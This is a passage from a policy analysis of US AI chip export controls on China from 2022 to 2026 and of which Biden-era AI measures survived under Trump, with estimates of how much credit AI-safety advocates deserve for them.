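Americans also needed a licence to help such factories with foreign equipment, including servicing it. Factories in China owned by American or allied companies got case-by-case review.

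The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing "for its military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", and for intelligence gathering and surveillance. AI features prominently in its reasons. The rule describes China using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous weapons and watch its own citizens. In BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), an official added that China was seeking to lead the world in AI by 2030. These reasons all concern what the Chinese state might do with AI that works as intended, rather than terrorists using a model or developers being unable to control one.

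BIS skipped the usual public comment period before the controls took effect, citing an "urgent need" to counter China. That haste fits securitisation theory, but the threat officials had accepted came from China's armed forces, and most safety advocates had a different threat in mind.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the rule, and Matheny and Amodei testified before the Senate in 2023. The advocacy that followed ChatGPT therefore can't have produced the rule, though it may have helped defend or extend it.

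### CSET's papers and CSET's people

Safety-motivated work before ChatGPT is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a five-year, $55 million grant to the center (CSET), filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". CSET, with Matheny as founding director, soon began publishing on chips. Khan's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019) identified lithography equipment as a key constraint on China's ability to make advanced chips.

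The papers argued mostly from democracy, human rights and military advantage, with occasional hints of the safety motive. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from January 2021, argued that control of chip production would let democracies ensure that technologies like AI develop "safely and ethically". CSET's *AI Chips* promised further reports on how to use the chip advantage "to ensure beneficial development and adoption of AI technologies". These phrases may reflect concern about AI catastrophe, but many people without that concern could have written them.

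If the papers had been the template for the rule, the two should match. They match only in part.

| Part of the 2022 rule | What CSET researchers had advised | What the government had already done |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chipmaking tools | Strongly in favour | Pressed the Dutch over ASML; listed SMIC |
| Limits on AI chips for all of China | Against, at least until tool controls were in place | Blocked sales to named supercomputer centres and companies |
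| Reach over foreign-made goods | Preferred joint controls with allies | Used the same method against Huawei |

The row on AI chips is the hardest to credit to the papers. Flynn warned that controlling chips without first controlling chipmaking tools would push China to make its own chips. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, the builders used Chinese processors instead, and the machine became the fastest in the world. Khan and Flynn wanted democracies to deny China the tools but keep selling it chips for peaceful commercial use. The 2022 rule restricted both tools and chips at once, which partly addressed Flynn's concern about sequence but directly contradicted the advice to keep selling chips.

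CSET's influence is easier to trace through its people than through its papers. According to government records obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought Buchanan over from CSET. CSET lists Chhabra as a co-author of a February 2020 paper. By the time of Brookings' *Global China* (2022), an event held a week before the rule, Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. Saif Khan, who had written or co-written several of the chip papers, also joined the White House.

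In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan describes a small group that arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. The group included Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins, many of whom had developed the theory in published work in 2019 and 2020. Buchanan was persuaded by a 2020 paper on scaling laws, by Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, which showed that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. GPT-3, a much larger language model that OpenAI released that May, seemed to confirm this. The evidence for restricting AI chips had thus become stronger after Flynn wrote, which may also explain why the rule went further than the early CSET papers.

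Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope", in Buchanan's words, while most of the government was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. This is nearly conclusive evidence that a few people who understood compute got the rule started, although Buchanan has an obvious interest in making the group seem important. It is weaker evidence that they did so for the sake of AI safety. Buchanan says the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies" and stands by the official reasons for them, such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking.

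### The case for military and industrial policy

Earlier export controls made the 2022 rule predictable, even to someone who knew nothing about AI safety. The US government had been blocking sales to China's military supercomputers since 2015. It added five more Chinese organisations to its export restriction list in June 2019, because of their work on next-generation supercomputers and their military ties, and another seven in April 2021, including the chip designer Phytium. The 2022 rule tightened the restrictions on 28 organisations already on the list.

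BIS had also learned why lists weren't enough. Chinese supercomputers used many parts made in foreign factories with American technology, and ordinary controls didn't cover those parts. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industry, made it hard for a seller to know where a chip would end up. If officials can't tell military buyers from civilian ones, a rule covering the whole country is the obvious next step, even if they have no view about advanced AI.

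The export controls also fitted US economic policy. Two months earlier, Congress had passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised chip factories in the United States. Atlantic Council's *US-China Semiconductor Standoff* (2023) treats the law and the controls as part of the same shift towards competition with China. Sullivan likewise grouped export controls with $52 billion for the domestic chip industry, efforts to attract foreign scientists and closer work with allies. He also cited the war in Ukraine, where he said Western technology restrictions had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could wear down an enemy as well as prevent sales.

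The controls were also politically easy. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that both parties in Congress welcomed them and that Republicans wanted more. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says Biden's officials built on earlier efforts and made them systematic, as part of a wider strategy for competing with China without war.

This explains very well why Washington restricted chip exports to China. It does less to explain why the rule appeared in October 2022, before most politicians had thought about AI, or why BIS set the performance threshold where it did. BIS scored a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the bit length of those operations, counted its highest score, and set the threshold at 4,800. Weapons simulations mostly use 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training uses 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, manages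 about 20 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, far below the 75 trillion needed to reach 4,800. At 16 bits it manages about 312 trillion, which puts it just over the threshold (312 × 16 = 4,992). The rule caught the A100 for its usefulness in AI, so somebody designed the threshold with neural networks in mind. But a general worried about Chinese military AI might have asked for the same threshold, so it is stronger evidence of influence by people who understood compute than by people who feared AI.

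### Ratings for the October 2022 rule

Safety-motivated research and hiring before 2023 deserves medium credit, but only barely, and the security argument that safety advocates made from 2023 deserves none. As a rough guess, the rule had a 60 percent chance of appearing by the end of 2022 with CSET's former staff in government, and a 40 percent chance without them. This allows for a hawkish government that was likely to do something similar eventually. If these estimates are right, the probability that the rule would not have appeared by then without those staff is at least one in three. But much of what they argued was about ordinary military competition, which safety advocates can't claim as their own, so the share for safety-motivated research and hiring falls to perhaps a quarter. The credit is mostly for the timing and the focus on AI chips, since the government was already restricting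 chipmaking tools.

The controls' durability also looks medium. The Wire China reports that BIS kept adding restrictions until January 2025. In March 2026, the Carnegie Endowment judged that the thinking behind Biden's strategy had lasted into Trump's second term, with some adjustments. But by then a senior House Democrat was attacking the sale of AI chips to China, so the limits had probably weakened.

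The effect on risk is low to medium. The rule made it somewhat harder for the Chinese government to build the most capable military AI, which is one route to catastrophe. It did nothing directly about misalignment in American models or about criminals using them. Even Buchanan gives the United States "zero points" if it doesn't use the time that a lead in computing power gives it. American controls also have drawbacks. ITIF argues that they sped up China's efforts to catch up in chips, and The Cairo Review argues that they made conflict over Taiwan more likely and cooperation on AI safety harder.

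## Chip export controls from 2023 to 2026

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, soon found a way around the October 2022 rule. For China it made the A800 and H800, versions of its two best chips that did AI calculations as fast as the originals but exchanged data just slowly enough not to need a licence. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 with a revision that took effect on 17 November. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS said the revision closed loopholes and limited China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage.

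The revision dropped the connection speed test, so the controls depended only on a chip's computing performance. It also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by taking delivery in Singapore. That requirement "remains fully in force", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). Ben Buchanan and colleagues inside the government pushed for the revision to fix their own rule.

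### How BIS scores a chip

Most of the later decisions depend on the arithmetic score from the 2022 rule, which BIS calls total processing performance, or TPP. The official formula starts from multiply-and-add steps and doubles them, because each step is two operations:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per operation

Chipmakers usually advertise speeds with the doubling already done, as in the table below.

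Any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Because a buyer can often replace one big chip with several small ones, the 2023 revision also covers chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 needs a licence, or at least advance notice to BIS, if its density reaches 1.6. For a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, the density threshold is 3.2.

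Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. Its area was about 814 square millimetres, which gave it a density of 2.9. Its score and density were both below the limits, and Nvidia had plainly designed the chip to meet them.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H20 (made for China) | 148 | 2,368 | 0.49 |
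| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.3 |

An H200 has 6.7 times the computing power of an H20, but their memory speeds are much closer, at about 4.8 and 4 terabytes per second. Running a finished model depends heavily on memory speed, while training depends more on computing power. The H20 was therefore good for running models but weak for training, so when the US government later allowed sales of the H200, it mainly loosened the limits on training.

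In December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of more chipmaking equipment and of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The memory restriction hurt Huawei, which needs high-bandwidth memory for its own AI chips. But the rule exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 to China. BIS again cited China's weapons and its military use of AI as the reasons for the controls.

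### The Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with most compliance due on 15 May (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Close allies could buy freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and most other countries each faced a cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap allowed each country about 49,900 H200s, fewer than some single American data centres contain. The rule also put controls on some model weights.

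This rule came closer than any other chip rule since 2023 to giving safety as a reason. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while allowing sales to buyers who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". In practice, these mitigations were mostly requirements to guard data centres against theft.

Anthropic publicly supported the rule in April 2025 and asked for parts of it to be stricter. Nvidia and several of the countries facing caps opposed it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS announced in May 2025, amid these protests, that it would not enforce the rule. Companies never had to comply with the most ambitious chip policy that safety advocates had supported.

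### Selling the H20, then the H200

At first, the Trump administration was stricter about China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, which stopped sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then lobbied the president in person, arguing that America gains when China depends on American chips. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits this lobbying with the reversal in July. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales, a payment that did not reduce any danger the H20 posed to the United States.

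Security experts, including former officials of the first Trump administration, protested the decision in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Phenomenal World quotes them calling it "a strategic misstep" that put America's economic and military edge in AI at risk. Lutnick explained the decision by saying that selling China enough chips would get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials took offence and told companies not to buy the H20, and China's internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether.

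That autumn, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused a new rule that would have extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 too, with the government taking 25 percent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau used to refuse licences for such chips by default, and it now reviews applications case by case. The new policy covers chips that score below 21,000 and are already on sale in the United States. Exporters must show that American customers will still have enough supply and that the buyer has proper security. The law firm Pillsbury adds that an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples,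 and that shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of those to American customers.

These conditions cover trade and security, and none concerns whether the buyer will train a model safely. The administration went ahead with the sales even though Dario Amodei compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. So in 2025 and early 2026, a chip company prevailed over both safety advocates and traditional China hawks by presenting its commercial argument as a way to win the AI race.

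By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200-class chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report cited in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Alibaba was approved for 75,000 and Tencent for 150,000, though the Pentagon has identified both as having ties to the Chinese military. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have as much computing power as 5.9 million H20s. Far fewer chips reached China than were approved. Approval did not guarantee a sale, and Nvidia described its shipments as limited, then said in November 2026 that they had stopped.

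### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that American controls therefore didn't stop a data centre in, say, Malaysia from renting chips to Chinese customers who could not have bought them without a licence.

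Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, about 758 H200s. The operator also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, because the Bureau thinks chips sent there are especially likely to be diverted. The same document formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

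Under its text, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026. Only data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". News reports disagreed about the timing. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said the rule would take effect in 90 days, while ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story of 16 November, said it would take effect immediately.

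The threshold is very low compared with the January policy, under which BIS approved 75,000 H200-class chips for Alibaba. That is about 99 times as many as Alibaba could rent in a foreign data centre before the new rule applied. BIS will review licences for the data centres case by case as well, so officials can refuse them but do not have to.

### What caused the November rule

Huang resigned on 12 November, four days before BIS released the rule, after scrutiny of ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the "long-awaited" rule a sign of how the Huang saga was influencing policy.

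The scandal can't have started the work on the remote access rule, because The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had already described the drafting by late August. The administration had also been preparing a replacement for the Diffusion Rule since at least February, when BIS sent one to the White House for review (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026), although the public description of that replacement didn't mention remote access.

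The scandal could still have set the release date, and Bayes' rule gives a rough probability that it did. If only the drafting schedule mattered, the export rule might have appeared in any week of a half-year period, so the chance of its appearing in the week after the resignation was about 0.04. If the scandal prompted the release, that chance might be 0.4. With a prior probability of 0.30 that the scandal prompted the release, the updated probability is (0.30 × 0.4) / (0.30 × 0.4 + 0.70 × 0.04), or about 0.81, so the Journal was probably right about the timing.

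Two other events that month could also have hurried the rule along. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and began promising investigations of Nvidia. On 12 November, senators wrote to the Commerce Department urging it to deal with remote access and smuggling, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). An estimate of 0.81 is therefore too high for the scandal alone.

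The government was also divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to protect relations with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, a very unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. Most likely, officials outside Commerce already wanted the rule, and the scandal weakened the people delaying it.

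The influence of safety advocates is harder to see. BIS's stated reasons include weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which Amodei had also warned senators about in 2023. BIS is concerned with powerful models in particular, since it exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops. Yet the harms it lists are again things a hostile government might do. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for protecting "America's lead in the AI race."

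On 20 November, a day after the House committee published the H200 approvals, Bessent said that older chips needed no further limits and that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". This suggests that the concern was limited, because someone who mainly feared Chinese companies training dangerous models would have worried about 880,000 H200-class chips. Bessent may have said this because Nvidia had stopped shipping them, but the policy still allowed the sales.

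### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have tried to make the controls harder for a president to relax, but have not yet passed a law. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate put it in its version of the defence bill in 2025, Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators dropped it that December. Its supporters mainly argued that American companies were short of chips. This argument has nothing to do with safety, and the bill would have given American developers more computing power.

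The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported chips are. Compute governance researchers had worked on such checks for years, so this bill has a clearer connection to safety advocates than most. A tracking requirement was among the proposals before the Senate in November 2026, ABC News reports. Others would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, or press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. The House has passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access. The November rule does much of what that bill would do, but a later administration could undo a rule more easily than a statute.

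The best chance for these bills in 2026 is the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported a group of chip restrictions for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced, though the new Congress may be more favourable to them. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that incoming Democratic committee chairs are already promising oversight of Nvidia and chips.

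### Did the controls slow China down?

The best evidence that they did is the shortage of computing power in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest for AI. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI put its computing capacity at about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* attributes the gap to chips. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

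A comparison of two sites doesn't show how two countries compare, and SpaceX may have concentrated more of its chips in one place. Still, Chinese companies have behaved as if they were short of chips, seeking licences for millions of H200-class chips and renting others abroad.

Smuggling suggests the same thing, since buyers would have little reason to smuggle chips they could easily buy at home. Phenomenal World puts the Chinese black market at $1 billion. It also cites a House committee's conclusion that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled investors in January 2025, had obtained Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. The Megaspeed case could be larger. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly ending up in China.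 Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department has since taken over the criminal case without alleging wrongdoing by Nvidia. Smuggling also makes the controls less effective, and no one has a reliable count of the smuggled chips.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) take the opposing view in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They argue that three years of restrictions narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models by forcing China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry. They cite usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for less than 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of the usage among its top models in 2026.

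That is a large change, but it's weak evidence about chips. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models, and its data leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Chinese models are cheap and often good enough, which could make them popular even if the best American models were well ahead. The senators who wrote to Commerce in November cited estimates that China's best models were still six to nine months behind.

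DeepSeek's work with Huawei supports the self-sufficiency argument more directly. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Running a finished model this way is easier than training a frontier model on Huawei chips, which requires thousands of them to work together for weeks.

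It is also hard to know how much of China's effort to replace American chips was a response to these controls, because the campaign against Huawei had already given Beijing a strong reason for it in 2019. Some of China's current chip shortage is also its own government's choice, because Beijing has been holding back purchases since 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying the H200, which was better than any chip they could get at home, to create demand for Chinese chips.

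Export controls can slow a company down without stopping it, a possibility left out of Phenomenal World's argument about DeepSeek. It argues that if the company managed without American chips, the controls were pointless, and if it got them illegally, the controls failed. Defenders and critics of the controls are probably both right, but about different periods. The controls have left China with less computing power so far, but they have also given Huawei a large captive market that will make later controls weaker.

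### Does a bigger American lead make a catastrophe less likely?

Slowing China down improves safety only if developers use the extra time for it or if China's own models are a major source of danger. The case for using the time goes back to Amodei's "breathing room" argument. With a lead of six to nine months, American developers could in principle delay a worrying model for a few months and still be first. The government's voluntary preview, set up in June 2026, takes up to 30 days, so it would use perhaps a seventh of the lead. The companies could use the rest for safety too, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are racing one another, and a chip rule aimed at China doesn't slow that race.

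Export controls may even speed up American AI development. AI chips are scarce, so one that Nvidia can't sell to Alibaba will usually go to another customer, quite possibly an American AI company. This makes the misalignment problem worse, because the companies closest to building a model nobody can control are American. Redirecting chips to American customers was the explicit purpose of the GAIN AI Act, which did not become law.

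Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that America needs a lead before it can be careful. They argue that a country racing to build AGI would not turn down the better chip. Their argument is suggestive, but a government planning for a long contest might also refuse the chip to avoid depending on a rival that could cut off supplies.

The safety case for the controls is stronger for misuse. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and if one of these could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, its developer could not withdraw it. Delaying that model by six months would give governments more time to prepare vaccines and fix vulnerable software. But Graylin and Rosenwasser think the restrictions are part of the reason Chinese companies publish their weights. If they are right, the controls delay dangerous models but also make it more likely that their weights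 will be published.

### Ratings for the controls from 2023 on

The security argument that safety advocates made from 2023 deserves low credit for the chip controls as a whole. The 2023 and 2024 rules mostly extended a policy that the same officials had begun before 2023. A generous guess is that the November 2026 rule had a 60 percent chance of adoption by the end of the year with the advocates' argument and a 50 percent chance without it, which implies about a 17 percent chance that its adoption depended on the argument. The argument might deserve medium credit for the Diffusion Rule, which was unusually ambitious and closer to what safety advocates wanted, but no one ever enforced that rule.

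The durability of these controls is medium. The licence requirement for the most advanced chips has survived a change of president, and the November rule strengthened it. But sales of the H200, which scores more than three times the original threshold, went from presumptively refused to possible because the president changed his mind. The rule on data centres is only weeks old.

The export controls have a low to medium effect in reducing the risk of misuse, including military use by the Chinese state, because China's shortage of computing power is real even if smuggling and rental have reduced it. Their effect on misalignment risk is low, and they could slightly increase that risk if the chips China doesn't get help American companies go faster.

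## Which Biden-era measures survived the change of president

The chip controls outlasted the president who introduced them, which suggests that calling a policy a security measure may protect it. A new president might hesitate to repeal something officials describe as vital to national defence, even if the other party adopted it. The change of president in January 2025 is a way to check this, because Donald Trump inherited some AI measures that Joe Biden had adopted for security reasons and others that he had adopted for different reasons. Trump had campaigned on repealing the biggest of them.

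### What Biden left behind

Some of these measures had no legal force. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House, with no penalty for breaking them. The companies promised to test their models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, partly by using outside experts. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, share information about risks with one another and the government, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images.

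Biden made some of this compulsory on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry, and demand information from it, for the sake of national defence. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the government about:

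- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from attackers;
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

Models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA had a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 101,000 H200 chips doing 16-bit arithmetic. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

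The red-team results were probably the most useful item for reducing catastrophic risk. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests of whether a model could help amateurs obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The order also listed evading human control through deception as an example of a dangerous ability. For about fifteen months, then, a binding federal requirement based on a defence statute covered loss of control as well as weapons and hacking, which extended the security argument beyond misuse.

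Most of the order's 36 pages assigned tasks to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write testing guidelines. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The White House science office had to set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, so that suppliers would notice a customer trying to buy part of a dangerous virus. Other parts dealt with discrimination, workers, privacy, consumer protection and visas.

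The order also required a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, which Biden signed in October 2024. It directed military and intelligence agencies to adopt the best models while managing the risks. It also made the US testing centre the industry's main government contact for safety testing, and called for it to test at least two frontier models before release, if the companies agreed. Companion guidance barred some government uses of AI.

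### The first day and the months after

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. According to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the federal code, the revocation is in section 2(ggg) of a new order. That is the 59th entry in a list, so it's unlikely that anyone weighed the reporting duty on its own merits that day. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the whole order, on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

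Three days later, in a second order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan for AI.

By then the reporting duty existed mainly as a draft rule. BIS had collected the information once, through a compulsory survey sent to companies on 26 January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would require companies to notify BIS every quarter of any model or computing cluster over the thresholds, then answer its detailed questions within 30 days.

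BIS justified the rule entirely on defence grounds. Makers of military aircraft and missile launchers were already using AI, it argued, so the government had to know which models American companies were building, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could tamper with them. BIS even wanted the results of self-replication tests partly to decide whether the defence industry needed more investment. The defence statute gave BIS the power to ask for this information, but it also made BIS present a safety question, whether a model can copy itself, as a question about military supply.

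The revocation left intact BIS's authority to demand information under the Defense Production Act, which came from a 2012 order by President Obama. BIS could therefore have rewritten the rule without relying on Biden's order and finished it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the rule was still on BIS's official agenda in September 2025, at the "Final Rule Stage". That was probably inertia, because the agenda also carried over many other old projects. In June 2026, as officials struggled to respond to Anthropic's Mythos model, Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* listed the collection of red-team results among the tools that Trump had discarded.

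### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) set out what the administration wanted to keep. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI, and the extracts in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) include a comparison with the space race. Most of the plan's more than 100 recommendations aim to speed up AI by removing regulation, building data centres and selling American technology abroad.

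The last three pages, under the heading of security, contain much of what safety advocates had asked for. They call for stricter enforcement of chip controls, an end to loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment, government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, and investment in biosecurity. The testing centre, which Commerce had renamed the month before, was assigned to work with developers to evaluate their models, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

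The plan also goes beyond misuse by calling for investment in interpretability (working out why a model produces a given answer), control and robustness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, called this the heart of the plan and described the opacity of frontier models as a serious national security risk. Calling it the heart of the plan seems generous, given how much of the plan concerns speed, but a Republican programme now included research on keeping models under control.

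Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on evaluations but warned that the plan's value would depend on later orders and agency action. The plan is a list of recommendations. It did not restore the requirement to report training runs, and frontier developers could decline to have their models tested.

### Twelve measures, before and after

In the table below, "security" means that officials gave defence or national security as the main reason when they adopted or proposed the measure.

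| Measure | Reason at adoption | Late 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China (2022–2024) | Security | In force | In force; looser for some chips, wider for data centres |
| Voluntary company commitments (July 2023) | Other: safety and trust | No legal force, so nothing to revoke | Hard to score |
| Duty to report large training runs (October 2023) | Security | Order revoked; draft rule still on the agenda | Gone |
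| Civil rights tasks for agencies (October 2023) | Other: equity | Order revoked | Gone |
| Worker protection tasks for agencies (October 2023) | Other: labour | Order revoked | Gone |
| US testing centre (November 2023) | Other: safety | Working, as CAISI | Working, as CAISSI |
| Cloud customer identification (January 2024) | Security | Still a proposal | No sign of a final rule |
| Rules for federal use and purchase of AI (2024) | Other: rights and safety | Replaced by similar rules | Replacement in use |
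| DNA synthesis screening (April 2024) | Security | Awaiting a rewrite | Hard to score |
| National Security Memorandum (October 2024) | Security | In force | Replaced in June 2026 |
| Checks on customers of chip factories (January 2025) | Security | In force | In force, and stricter |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Security | On the books, unenforced | Repealed |

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum. It also cites M-25-21, the Trump administration's guidance on federal use of AI, as the current standard for ordinary agencies. That guidance replaced Biden's version in April 2025 but kept several of its requirements, such as testing high-impact systems before use. A January 2026 hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026) describes the testing centre as still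 operating. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 BIS rule repealing the Diffusion Rule also made it harder for chip factories to show that a customer's advanced chips fall outside the controls.

It is less certain whether the cloud proposal survived. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy made in March 2025. In 2026, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* included it among neither the pending nor the withdrawn rules, but that summary covers only rules affecting international trade, so the omission is weak evidence of the proposal's status.

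It is unclear whether the remaining two measures survived. Nobody could repeal the voluntary commitments, and each company decided whether to keep them. Trump ordered a rewrite of Biden's synthesis screening framework in May 2025, but the Action Plan then called for tougher enforcement of screening.

### Counting the results

That leaves ten measures. This section counts a measure as surviving if it was still in force in December 2026, or if a successor served much the same purpose at that date.

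| | Survived | Gone or never finished |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted for security reasons | 3 | 3 |
| Adopted for other reasons | 2 | 2 |

Half of each group survived, so on this count the label made no difference at all.

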